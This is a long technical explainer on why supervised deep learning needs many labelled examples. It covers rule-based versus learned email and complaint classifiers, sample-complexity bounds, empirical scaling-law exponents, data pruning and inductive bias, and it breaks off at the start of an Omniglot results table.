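# Why supervised deep learning needs so many labelled examples, and how the cost of labels shapes which AI systems get built

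## Labelled examples and written rules

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from examples that come with the right answer. That answer is the example's label, such as "tumour" for a scan or "spam" for an email. Most labels have come from annotators, people who look at the examples one by one and mark them. In an older approach, people write down what they know as facts and rules, and a program applies them to make the same decisions. Such a program is called a knowledge-based system, or symbolic system. The expert systems of the 1980s are the best-known kind.

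*Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, Sebastiani's early survey of sorting documents by subject, reports that most working systems used hand-written rules until the late 1980s, and that learning from labelled documents took over during the 1990s, at least among researchers.

A shop that wants to send complaints to one team and all other email to another must first decide what counts as a complaint. *Automatically Identifying Complaints in Social Media* (Preoțiuc-Pietro, Găman and Aletras, 2019) uses a definition from linguistics, in which a complaint presents a state of affairs that breaches the writer's favourable expectation. A complaint needn't be bad-tempered under this definition. In one of the paper's examples, a customer complains by saying hi and mentioning that a necklace ordered over a week ago still hasn't arrived. "You suck" isn't a complaint, because nothing in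 it shows what the writer had expected.

### Building the sorter from rules

The quickest rule to write is a list of keywords, such as one that sends any email containing "refund", "broken" or "still waiting" to the complaints team. This will catch a fair number of complaints, but it will also catch an email asking whether gift cards qualify for a refund, and it will miss complaints that use none of the keywords, like the one about the necklace. So someone adds exceptions, and then exceptions to those. Sebastiani reproduces a rule of the kind used in Construe, the news agency Reuters' system for filing stories. A story went under Wheat if it contained "wheat" and any of "farm", "commodity" or "tonnes"; "bushels" and "export"; or "wheat" and "winter" but not "soft". An outsider would be unlikely to think of that last condition. Writing a rule like this took someone who knew the subject, usually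 working with a second person who knew how to put rules into the system.

A fuller knowledge-based system keeps its facts and rules in one place and has a separate component, the inference engine, that applies the rules to the facts. For the shop, the facts might be that order 4417 left the warehouse on 1 March, that the shop promises delivery within five days, that today is 10 March, that there is no record of delivery, and that the buyer has just written in about the order. The rule base might contain these:

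1. If the promised date has passed and there is no record of delivery, the order is late.
2. If an order is late and its buyer writes in about it, the buyer's expectation has failed.
3. If a buyer's expectation has failed, the email is a complaint.

The engine looks for rules whose conditions hold. At first only rule 1 qualifies, and it adds the fact that order 4417 is late. That fact triggers rule 2, whose conclusion triggers rule 3. This is called forward chaining. An engine can also run backwards, starting from a question such as "is this a complaint?" and looking for facts that would establish it. Either way, anyone can trace afterwards why the email went where it did, and the system works from the first day, before the shop has received any emails. The weak spot is the earlier step of turning a customer's free-form writing into facts the rules can use.

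### Building it from labels

The other way starts from old emails. Annotators mark each one "complaint" or "other", without having to explain why. A program learns from the larger share of the marked emails, the training set. The rest, the test set, is held back until the end and used to measure how often the finished model is wrong on new cases. Sebastiani insists on this separation because a model that had already seen the test answers would get an unrealistically good score. Users of the system care about the error on new cases, which a learning curve plots against the number of training examples. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019) calls this error generalization error, though some authors reserve that term for the gap between performance on the test set and on the training set.

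Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues labelled tweets, which are similar to short emails, as complaints or non-complaints. Two of them, both experienced annotators, practised on 100 tweets and then independently labelled the same 1,971 messages to customer-service accounts. Their agreement was 0.731 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even experts with a one-sentence definition disagreed on a fair number of tweets and had to discuss them. They ended with 1,232 complaints and 739 non-complaints, then added 1,478 other tweets to the non-complaints, for a total of 3,449 tweets.

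A simple model for such data is logistic regression. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, explain it this way: the model has a number, called a weight, for each word or other feature of the text. It multiplies each word's count by the word's weight, adds everything up together with a constant b, and gets a score z. A formula then squeezes z into a probability between 0 and 1:

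p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If p is above 0.5, the email goes to the complaints team. All the knowledge is in the weights, which training sets using the labels.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how. The model counts only two words, "still" and "thank". Both weights and b start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every email. The first training email is "my parcel still hasn't arrived", with label 1 for complaint. The error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Each weight changes by the error times the word's count times a small constant called the learning rate (0.5 here). The weight for "still" rises by 0.25, and so does b. The weight for "thank" doesn't change because the word isn't in the email. For the same email, p is now 0.62, which is closer to the label.

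The next email, "thank you for the quick delivery", has label 0. The model gives it 0.56, which is too high, so the weight of "thank" drops to −0.28 and b to −0.03, and p for this email falls to 0.42. But b is used for every email, so lowering it also reduces p for the first email from 0.62 to 0.55, which undoes part of the earlier correction. Corrections often interfere with one another in this way, so the program takes small steps and keeps going through the examples until the average error stops falling.

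The general name for the procedure is gradient descent. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs. For each knob, the program calculates whether a tiny turn would raise or lower the error on the labelled examples, and by how much. It then turns each knob a little in the direction that lowers the error.

Logistic regression gives "great" the same effect in "great service" as in "great, another delay". A neural network can make a word's effect depend on the words around it. It consists of many small units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass the result through a simple non-linear function, and some units take the outputs of others as their inputs. A deep neural network stacks many layers of these units. In a network for photographs, LeCun and colleagues explain, the first layer typically learns to detect edges, the second finds arrangements of edges, and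 later layers combine these into parts of familiar objects. The network learns these features during training, so nobody has to design them. An algorithm called backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers to calculate how changing each weight would affect the error, and gradient descent uses the results to adjust the weights and reduce the error. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a typical deep-learning system might have hundreds of millions of weights and hundreds of millions of labelled training examples.

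### What people have to supply

For the rule-based sorter, people write general rules, each meant to cover cases nobody has seen yet. For the learned sorter, they label particular cases, and the program generalizes from them. Sebastiani thought labelling was easier, even for an organisation starting with no labelled documents, arguing that it is easier to pick out instances of a concept than to describe it in words. This is plausible, but he gives no measurements of how long either task takes.

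The complaint tweets do give his argument some support. A person writing rules for complaints would probably begin with angry words and exclamation marks. Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues found that the words most typical of complaints were "not", "my", "working" and "still", that words for negative emotion were not among the most distinctive, and that exclamation marks were more typical of tweets that weren't complaints. Logistic regression on word counts got 79.8% of tweets right, compared with 64.2% for answering "not a complaint" every time. When the model's only input was the output of VADER, a rule-based program for measuring sentiment, it got 66.0%. VADER's rules were written for sentiment, and nobody had written good ones for complaints, so this isn't a fair comparison of rules and labels. Features that linguists associate with complaining, such as polite hedges and mentions of time,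 did no better, at 65.7%.

A general rule is sometimes much easier to supply than labelled examples. The helpdesk system in *Cognitive system to achieve human-level accuracy in automated assignment* (2018) routes emails with a learned classifier, but written rules can overrule it, partly because managers rename, split or merge support teams overnight. No past email is labelled with the new team's name, so the classifier has no examples to learn from, but a rule can cover the change the same day. In *Message Classification in the Call Center*, staff waited for examples instead. When new products brought new kinds of question, they added categories and emails and retrained the classifier on the old and new data together.

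### Labels that nobody made on purpose

Some labels are a by-product of other work and require no extra annotation. As Sebastiani points out, an organisation that has sorted its mail by hand for years already has a labelled archive. *Development of email classifier in Brazilian Portuguese using feature selection* (2019) took its labels from a help desk's stock replies. If an agent had answered an email with the stock reply for a certain problem, the email was evidently about that problem. This method yielded 28 emails per category on average, and the final experiment used eight categories with 42 emails each. In a sample of longer exchanges, 45% of the customers' third emails asked a further question, mostly because the first answer had not addressed the problem. The stock reply would then be a wrong label, so the project dropped all exchanges of more than three emails.

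By-product labels can add little accuracy even when they are plentiful. Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues collected 18,218 tweets with hashtags such as #badservice, treated them all as complaints, and took the same number of random tweets as non-complaints. The new data was about ten times the size of their existing dataset. Adding it directly to the training set lowered accuracy from 80.5%, their best result until then, to 77.2%. Accuracy rose to 81.2% only when they used a technique that let the model treat the old and new data differently.

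Data with no labels, such as the shop's unsorted inbox or most of the text on the web, is far more abundant than labelled data. In a lecture at the University of Washington, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) give ImageNet, a collection of photographs with a category for each, as their example of labelled data. They warn that such data gets extremely expensive and that the world contains a limited amount of it. As an alternative, they propose training first on a large unlabelled dataset and then on a small labelled one.

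The first of these steps is pretraining, which for a language model means predicting the next word. Given "my parcel still hasn't", the model assigns a probability to every word that might follow. The next word in the text is "arrived", and gradient descent adjusts the weights just as it does for the email sorter. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that this is straightforwardly supervised learning, with labels that a program generates from raw text. Because no annotator has to write these labels, the model can learn from an enormous number of them. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of their textbook, say that language models are usually trained on trillions to tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The second step is fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one particular task, and those examples usually do need labels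 from annotators.

A system can therefore need a lot of data without needing a lot of hand-made labels, and today's language models are the clearest example. In *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification*, Mu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested pretrained models on the same 3,449 complaint tweets. The table compares their results with the earlier ones. The two experiments divided the tweets differently, so small differences in the results mean little.

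| Method | Accuracy | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "not a complaint" | 64.2% | Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues |
| Word counts, logistic regression | 79.8% | Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues |
| Neural network without pretraining on other text (LSTM) | 80.2% | Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues |
| Word counts, logistic regression | 81.4% | Mu and colleagues |
| Pretrained network (BERT-large), fine-tuned on the labelled tweets | 89.4% | Mu and colleagues |
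| Chat model (GPT-3.5), no labelled tweets, best prompt | 89.7% | Mu and colleagues |

The LSTM was barely more accurate than the word-count model, and Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues thought the small training set was probably part of the reason. With no more labels, BERT-large made just over half as many errors as the word-count model. It is also a much bigger network than the LSTM, so pretraining may not explain all of the improvement. GPT-3.5, a chat model long since surpassed by newer ones, was given no labelled tweets, only an instruction to say whether each tweet was a complaint. Its accuracy fell as low as 80.4% with other wordings of the instruction, and it was mostly less accurate than BERT on five other classification tasks. Mu and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the tweets and their labels were in its pretraining text.

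Even here, some hand-made labels are still needed. GPT-3.5's accuracy can be measured only because 690 of the tweets in the test set had labels to check it against. The model had also been trained on written instructions and human feedback before Mu and colleagues used it, so people had already supplied answers to other questions, and someone else had paid for them. Jurafsky and Martin describe the arrival of prompting in 2019 as a revolution, because until then solving a language problem had meant labelling data and training a classifier. Yet in their 2025 draft they still call supervised learning the most common way to classify text, since a language model may make things up or fail to explain its choice.

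The shop can get its sorter by writing rules, labelling emails, extracting labels from an archive, or prompting a model that other people have already trained. Each method draws on a different kind of human work. Two people can manage to label a few thousand short messages. A system would be harder to build if every example were a scan that only a radiologist could read, or if the emails were in a language with few annotators and little text on the web. In such cases, the price of labels can decide which method people use and whether they build the system at all.

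## Why accuracy takes so many labelled examples

With 3,449 labelled tweets, the word-count model for complaints still got about one tweet in five wrong. More labels would probably reduce the error, but it's hard to predict how many it would take to gain a few more points of accuracy. Learning theory gives an exact guarantee for a simplified version of the problem, but for deep networks people have had to measure how accuracy changes as labels are added.

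### A guarantee for a finite list of rules

Suppose the shop's learner has to pick one rule from a finite list of candidates, H. The shop chooses 100 words, and each rule treats each word as required, forbidden or irrelevant. An email counts as a complaint if it contains every required word and no forbidden ones. There are 3^100 such rules, a number with 48 digits. Suppose also that one of them is exactly right, that the training emails are a random sample of the kind of email the shop will go on receiving, and that the learner always returns a rule that fits all the training emails. Then this many labelled emails are enough:

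m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of labelled examples, and ε (epsilon) is the highest error on new emails that the shop will accept. |H| is the number of rules on the list, and ln is the natural logarithm. Any random sample can be unrepresentative by chance, so the shop also accepts a risk, δ (delta), of ending up with a rule whose error exceeds ε. For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, m is 20 × (109.9 + 4.6), or about 2,290 emails. The number of examples a learner needs for a given ε and δ is its sample complexity, and the formula gives an upper limit on it. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin credit the result to a 1987 paper by Blumer and others.

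Schapire and Mittal (2013) prove the formula in *COS 511*, a set of Princeton lecture notes. They call a rule bad if its true error is above ε. If ε is 5%, a bad rule gets a random email right with a probability of at most 0.95, so it gets 100 emails in a row right with a probability of at most 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. For m emails, the probability is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is never more than e^(−εm). Any one bad rule is therefore very unlikely to get a few hundred emails all right. But the list of rules is enormous, so at least one bad rule might do so by luck. The chance of that is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

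The calculation has to cover every rule the learner could have returned, which is why it includes |H|. Schapire and Mittal explain that it can't be done only for the rule the learner did return. The learner picked that rule because it fits those particular emails, so its perfect record on them is no longer a matter of chance.

Going from 100 words to 200 squares the number of rules but only roughly doubles m, to about 4,490. Cutting δ from 1% to 0.1% adds just 46 emails. Improving accuracy takes many more, since halving ε doubles m. The formula also shows that an expert could reduce the number of labels needed by removing rules from the list before training starts.

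Many useful lists of rules are infinite. In 1989, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues dealt with these in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* by replacing the size of the list with its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. They illustrate this with the concept of a man of "medium build", defined as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". On a chart of weight against height, the concept is a rectangle. There are infinitely many rectangles, but a learner that draws the smallest one around the positive examples needs at most (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples, counting both positive and negative, which is 480 for 5% error and 99% confidence. Their general theorem, which covers any class with the same VC dimension of 4, gives about 5,100. Both are valid upper limits, but one is more than ten times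 the other, so such limits are a poor guide to how many examples a particular task will need.

This assumes that a perfect rule is available. When it isn't, the gap between a rule's error on the training examples and its error on new cases shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many.

### Why these bounds don't fit deep networks

A network with 100 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^(3.2 billion) possible settings, so ln|H| is about 2.2 billion. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, the formula requires 44 billion labelled examples. ImageNet's usual training set has 1.2 million. With that many, the formula guarantees only that the error rate is no more than about 1,800. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can't go above 1 anyway. But *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning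 Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) reports that a network trained on those 1.2 million images chose the right one of 1,000 categories 77.5% of the time.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that networks trained on randomly labelled images still learned to fit every training label, although those labels contained nothing that could help with new images. The same kind of network does well on new images when it is trained on the true labels. The list of candidate rules is the same in both cases, so its size can't explain why only the second network generalizes, however the settings are counted.

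A popular explanation is that training tends to find the simplest of the many settings that fit the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, think this explanation has a gap, because classical theory has a theorem linking good generalization to a small class of rules, but they find none linking it to the simplicity of a single network. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks decades-old theory already covers the case. Wilson favours a bound in which ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|. P(h) is a weight assigned to each rule h before seeing the data, and rules with shorter descriptions get higher weights. To calculate the bound, one trains a network, compresses it and measures the size of the compressed file. The bound can be meaningful even for a huge network if the network compresses well.

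Wilson's bound comes close to the kind of theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues want, but it doesn't explain why networks trained on real tasks should compress well. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the meaningful bounds for large language models applied to compressed versions, such as a copy of LLaMA 2 with its weights cut to two bits each, and not to the models people use. Even a good bound gives only a maximum error, and someone deciding whether to buy another 10,000 labels needs a forecast of the actual error.

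### Measured learning curves

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how a network's accuracy depends on the amount of training data. They shuffled a large training set, trained networks on a small part of it, such as 0.1%, and then roughly doubled that share at each step. They scored every network on the same held-out examples. At each step they also searched for the best network size, because a network that is too small stops improving however much data it gets. The work took about 50 years of processor time.

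They did this for four kinds of task: translating German into English, predicting the next word or character of a text, classifying ImageNet photographs, and transcribing speech. The networks are long obsolete, but the pattern they found has held up well. Over a wide range of dataset sizes, the error followed a power law:

error = α · m^β

The constant α sets the height of the curve, and the negative exponent β sets how steeply the error falls. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the curve is a straight line with slope β. The theory that Hestness and colleagues reviewed mostly predicted a β of −0.5 or −1, but they measured exponents mostly between −0.07 and −0.35.

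This difference greatly affects how much data someone has to pay for. Halving the error means growing the dataset by a factor r, where r^β = 1/2, so r = 2^(1/|β|). That is 4 times as many examples when β is −0.5, about 7 times as many when it is −0.35, and about 20,000 times as many when it is −0.07. The last column of the table applies this formula to each task.

| Task | What they measured | β | Growth in data to halve it |
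|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, correct category among the top five guesses | Error rate | −0.488 | 4 times |
| Photographs, first guess correct | Error rate | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech | Share of characters wrong | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | Share of tokens wrong | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | Cross-entropy | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy | −0.066 | 39,000 times |

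Cross-entropy, used in the bottom half of the table, is a penalty for giving the true next word a low probability, not an error rate. Because nobody can predict text perfectly, halving it may be impossible with any amount of data. The translation figure is a projection from the best network at each data size. When Hestness and colleagues kept the network's size fixed and allowed for a floor below which its error wouldn't fall, they got exponents of −0.30 and −0.36, which would mean 7 to 10 times the data to halve the part of the error above the floor.

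Even with an exponent in the top half, reducing error takes a lot of labels. A hypothetical classifier with a β of −0.3 and 20% error after 10,000 labels would need about 100,000 labels to reach 10%, a million to reach 5%, and 10 million to reach 2.5%. The final 2.5-point drop would take 9 million of those labels, even though the first 10,000 had already removed most of the error.

The straight line holds only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With very little data, a network can do no better than guess. In the ImageNet experiments this "small data region" lasted until there were about 25 photographs per category, so the first 25,000 labels barely improved accuracy. The power-law region comes next. Eventually the curve should flatten into a region of irreducible error, because some cases are ambiguous however good the model is and some labels are wrong. Hestness and colleagues saw this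 last region only in toy problems. On the real tasks they ran out of data or computing power first, though individual networks did reach their own limits. A speech network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million weights at around 860 hours.

A project can use the same method on its own data by training on parts of a first batch of labels, plotting accuracy against the number of labels, and extending the curve to estimate the accuracy a bigger batch would give. Some models of labelling costs start from such a curve. The first batch has to be big enough for the model to do better than guessing, and the later data has to resemble the earlier data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep-learning theory, warns that adding lower-quality text changes what the model is learning from, and that extrapolations are fragile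 when conditions change.

Better networks lowered the curves (a smaller α) without making them steeper (the same β). Hestness and colleagues compared two quite different designs for predicting words, and the slopes agreed to within about 1%. Two designs for speech agreed just as closely. When the curve is so flat, lowering it even slightly can save a lot of data. For predicting characters, a different version of gradient descent lowered the curve by about 5%. With a slope of around −0.095, getting the same improvement from data would have taken about 1.7 times as much text. But each further halving of the error still required multiplying the data by the same factor as before.

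### Rare cases and the slope of the curve

The classical learning-curve exponents of −0.5 and −1 apply to problems of limited complexity, where a learner eventually runs out of new things to learn. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) suspected that flatter curves arise when the data always contains something new to learn, and built about the simplest model that would show this.

In the model, the world consists of separate cases, numbered from the most common to the rarest. Case i turns up with probability θ_i. The learner simply memorises. It gets a case right if it has seen that case before and wrong if it hasn't. After m examples, it makes a mistake on case i if the case was absent from all m of them, which has probability (1 − θ_i)^m, and then turns up next, which has probability θ_i. Adding this up over all cases gives the expected error:

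error = Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^m

The curve's shape depends on how common the different cases are. If there are 100 equally common cases, the error after m examples is 0.99^m, which is 37% after 100 examples and about 0.004% after 1,000. This is a much faster fall than in any of the curves Hestness and colleagues measured.

Real data is seldom so even. Word frequencies, for example, roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency of an item is a power of its rank. In Hutter's model this means that θ_i is proportional to 1/i^(1+a), where a is a positive number. The smaller a is, the more of the total belongs to rare cases. Leaving out constants, the exponent follows in four steps:

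1. A case with probability θ turns up about mθ times in m examples. The learner has therefore almost certainly seen the cases that are much more common than 1/m and has probably missed those that are much rarer.
2. The boundary lies at the rank k where 1/k^(1+a) = 1/m, so k = m^(1/(1+a)).
3. The error is roughly the combined probability of all cases beyond rank k. Summing 1/i^(1+a) from k onwards gives something proportional to k^(−a).
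4. Putting in the value of k from step 2 gives an error proportional to m^(−a/(1+a)).

This is a power law with β = −a/(1+a), the same exponent that Hutter derives more carefully. If a is 1, β is −0.5 and the boundary k is the square root of m, so the learner knows roughly the 10 most common cases after 100 examples and the 100 most common after 10,000. If a is 0.43, β is −0.3, about the slope for photographs and speech. If a is 0.1, β is −0.09, close to the slope for predicting characters.

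The shop gets emails about late parcels every day, but it might hear only once a year from a customer whose gift card was issued in the wrong currency. An annotator labelling emails at random will label hundreds about late parcels before reaching one about the gift card, and the memorising learner gains nothing new from nearly all of those labels. Each further drop in the error curve depends on still rarer cases.

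Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning. It can't generalize from one message about a late parcel to another with different wording, which is what neural networks are built to do. He still believes it captures at least one true reason for the power laws, but he doesn't know whether the formula for β holds outside the model. Allowing for wrong labels adds other terms to the error but leaves the Zipf part unchanged.

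Photographs have a long tail too. Sun and colleagues at Google used a collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. It had more than 2 million pictures of flowers but only 131 of train conductors, and over 3,000 categories had fewer than 100 images each. An algorithm had assigned 375 million labels using web pages and user feedback, and about 20% of them were wrong. The team trained networks on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full set, then fine-tuned them on smaller sets with good labels. Each time the initial training set grew by a given factor, scores for finding objects in photographs rose by about the same number of points. Sun and colleagues called this growth logarithmic, and Hestness and colleagues found that description curious. It's hard to tell a logarithm from a flat power law over a range of 10 to 300 million images, and a logarithm can't continue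 indefinitely when the score has a maximum. In either case, each further gain requires multiplying the amount of data.

More recent work has tested the link between rare cases and exponents. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives the same formula as Hutter and relates it to a theory in which a network learns separate skills, starting with those needed most often in its training data. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) compares the formula with experiments on five distributions with tails of different lengths. Ignoring the minus signs, the predicted exponents ran from 0.231 to 0.524 and the measured ones from 0.240 to 0.550. This is a close match, at least when the experimenter knows the tail in advance.

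For ordinary text, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent from two measurements. The first is how quickly the statistical connection between two words fades with distance. If it fades as n^(−b) at a distance of n words, a model trained on P words can detect it only where it exceeds the sampling noise, which shrinks as P^(−1/2). The useful distance is therefore about P^(1/(2b)). The second is how quickly the next word becomes more predictable as the model looks further back. If the remaining uncertainty falls as n^(−g), the avoidable part of the loss falls as P^(−g/(2b)). The argument resembles Hutter's, with faint long-distance connections in place of rare cases. Without any fitting to the learning curves, the predicted exponents agreed well with those of small language models trained on children's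 stories and on Wikipedia articles.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, disagree that the exponent depends on the data. They argue that it is always about one third for today's large language models because of softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. On this view, the data changes only α. In toy experiments reported in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), changing the power law in the data left the exponent at one third. Liu and Gore also show that one third fits the results of Chinchilla, a well-known set of language-model experiments. But earlier fits to Chinchilla that left the exponent free gave 0.28 and 0.37, so those results don't settle the matter. The far lower exponents that Hestness and colleagues found for text don't clearly refute the claim either, because Liu and Gore subtract the unavoidable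 part of the loss before fitting the curve.

Both theories are about predicting the next word, and neither yet explains much about tasks with hand-made labels. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still treats the origin of the exponents as an open question, and the Data, the architecture and the training method are all candidates. If Liu and Gore are right, halving a language model's avoidable loss takes 8 times as much data whatever the text, but if the data sets the exponent, choosing the data differently might change it.

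### Throwing examples away

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) tried data pruning, which means training on a chosen subset of the examples. They reasoned that if the error falls so slowly as training examples are added, many of them must be redundant, and a smaller, well-chosen set might do as well.

"Beyond neural scaling laws" first works out the theory for a perceptron, a network with a single unit, which learns from labels supplied by another perceptron, the teacher. A briefly trained model ranks the examples by difficulty, with hard ones close to the boundary between the two classes and easy ones far from it. When data is plentiful, it's best to keep the hard examples, because they show where the boundary runs. The easy ones are more useful when data is scarce, since the learner doesn't yet know roughly where the boundary lies. If the share of examples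 kept is fixed, say at the hardest half, the error eventually falls with the same power-law exponent as it would without pruning. Beating the power law requires keeping a smaller and smaller share as the pool grows. In theory, the error can then fall exponentially with the number of examples kept.

But the ranking has to be very good. If the ranking model's boundary is 10 degrees off the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of the data brings no further benefit in the long run. At 20 degrees off, the limit is 46%, and the curve goes back to a power law.

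Experiments with image networks matched the main predictions. On three datasets, including ImageNet, the error fell faster than a power law when Sorscher and colleagues pruned larger pools more heavily. But most of the ranking methods they tested did poorly on ImageNet, and the best could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. Discarding 20% at random would have raised the top-five error by roughly a tenth, going by the exponent that Hestness and colleagues measured. Sorscher and colleagues point out that ImageNet's makers had already filtered out many uninformative pictures, so a messier collection might allow heavier pruning.

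Later studies disagree about how much pruning can help. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score examples one at a time generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, and the biggest savings would require keeping that little. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey, accepts that pruning a dataset well can improve the exponent, which a random subset leaves unchanged. Another approach is to make hard examples instead of searching for them. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) tests a method that favours computer-generated images that are hard for the classifier. On a 100-category version of ImageNet, it reached the same accuracy as ordinary generation with 7.5 times fewer images, and on the 1,000-category version it did better with 20 times fewer. Both comparisons are with other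 synthetic images, not with photographs that people have labelled.

Pruning also tends to reduce the cost of training but not of labelling, because most methods need every example's label to rank the examples. Sorscher and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need labels. It groups similar images together and treats those far from the centre of their group as hard. It did about as well as the best of the other methods, and a project could in principle use it before paying any annotators. In their ImageNet experiments, however, they also had to keep the pruning from emptying some categories, which takes labels or at least a good estimate of them. If a project could do without those labels, it would save about a fifth of its labelling, but halving the error on the model's first guess would still take about nine times as many labels.

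## How prior knowledge cuts the number of labels needed

Prior knowledge of the task can save far more labels than removing redundant examples. The bound for a finite list of rules gives a rough idea of how many.

### Twenty yes-or-no attributes

Suppose the shop describes each email by 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it mentions an order, whether the promised delivery date has passed and whether the customer has written before. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. The shop will accept 5% error and wants 95% confidence, so ε and δ are both 0.05 and the bound comes to 20 × (ln|H| + 3).

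If the shop assumes nothing, each combination could be either a complaint or another kind of email, so there are 2^1,048,576 candidate rules. The logarithm of that number is about 727,000, and the bound is about 14.5 million labelled emails, far more than the million or so different emails that can exist. The table shows the effect of assuming more. An "and" rule treats each attribute as required, forbidden or irrelevant, as the rules for 100 words did in the earlier example.

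| What the shop assumes | Rules on the list | Labelled emails that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2^1,048,576 | 14.5 million |
| The right rule is an "and" rule | 3^20 | 500 |
| Only five attributes matter, and an expert names them | 2^32 | 500 |
| Both | 3^5 | 170 |

These numbers are sufficient, but fewer labels can be enough. In the first row, if all combinations are equally common, a learner that memorises the emails it has seen and labels the rest by coin toss reaches 5% error once it has seen 90% of the combinations. That takes about 2.4 million random emails, a sixth of the bound. In the third row, the five attributes have only 32 combinations, so 32 emails, one for each combination, would be enough to determine every label.

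Still, no learner could do much better than the memoriser in the first row, because when any labelling is possible, the labels of the combinations it has seen give no information about the others. A learner can generalize only if it prefers some rules to others before it sees any data. This preference is called inductive bias.

A wrong assumption can cause errors that extra labels won't fix. Suppose the expert leaves out the attribute for whether the parcel has arrived. One email in five is about a late order. Half of these come from people still waiting, and half from people who only want to say that the parcel has turned up. No rule that uses the remaining attributes can tell the two groups apart, so the sorter will get at least 10% of all emails wrong. The bound no longer applies, because the right rule isn't on the list.

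### Assumptions built into a network

People who design neural networks usually make much weaker assumptions, which they build into the connections between units. A convolutional network for photographs has small filters that each cover a few neighbouring pixels, and it applies the same filter at every position in the image. This design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Once a filter can detect an ear in the top left corner, it can detect one in the bottom right, so the training set doesn't need ears in every position.

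A vision transformer has much less of this built in. It cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. The network has to learn from the data how the patches relate to each other in space.

The experiments in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, show how this affects the number of training images needed. They compared a transformer with a convolutional network that needed about the same computing power, training both on random subsets of the 300 million images that Sun and colleagues had used. The transformer did much worse with 9 million images but better with 90 million or more. A larger pair of networks showed the same reversal. On the even smaller ImageNet dataset, a large transformer did worse than a smaller one.

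The assumptions built into convolutional networks help when labelled data is scarce and do little harm when it is plentiful, because they are roughly true of photographs. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on a labelled collection much larger than ImageNet, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The networks matched the reported results of transformers that had used comparable computing power, and the best one classified 90.4% of ImageNet images correctly. The same assumptions would be useless for a spreadsheet whose columns could be in any order.

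The choice of architecture still matters for small datasets. *IBiT* (2025) calls convolutional networks the dominant design in specialised fields where datasets are small and pretraining on a large image collection isn't possible. Its method adds learned masks to a transformer so that it can imitate a convolutional network and learn from much smaller datasets. Pretraining can also make up for the assumptions that transformers lack. According to *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), big transformers overfitted when trained from scratch on small datasets, and pretraining without labels largely fixed this.

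### Characters as drawing programs

People can make much stronger assumptions when they know how the data was produced. In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum released Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, along with a test of learning from one example. The learner sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 images from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

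Their own system, Bayesian Program Learning, treats a character as a small program for drawing it. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes this program as a hierarchical procedure that can generate new examples of the character. Given one image, the system searches for a drawing procedure that would plausibly have produced it. Two people's versions of a letter may differ in many pixels but come from nearly the same pen movements, so a description in strokes carries over from one example to the next much better than a description in pixels.

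The table gives error rates from a later progress report by Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), *The Omniglot challenge*. Before the test, every system trained on characters from other alphabets, either 30 alphabets (964 characters) or five (146 characters on average). The prototypical network trained on many randomly generated one-example tests.

| Learner | Error after 30 alphabets | Error after 5 alphabets |
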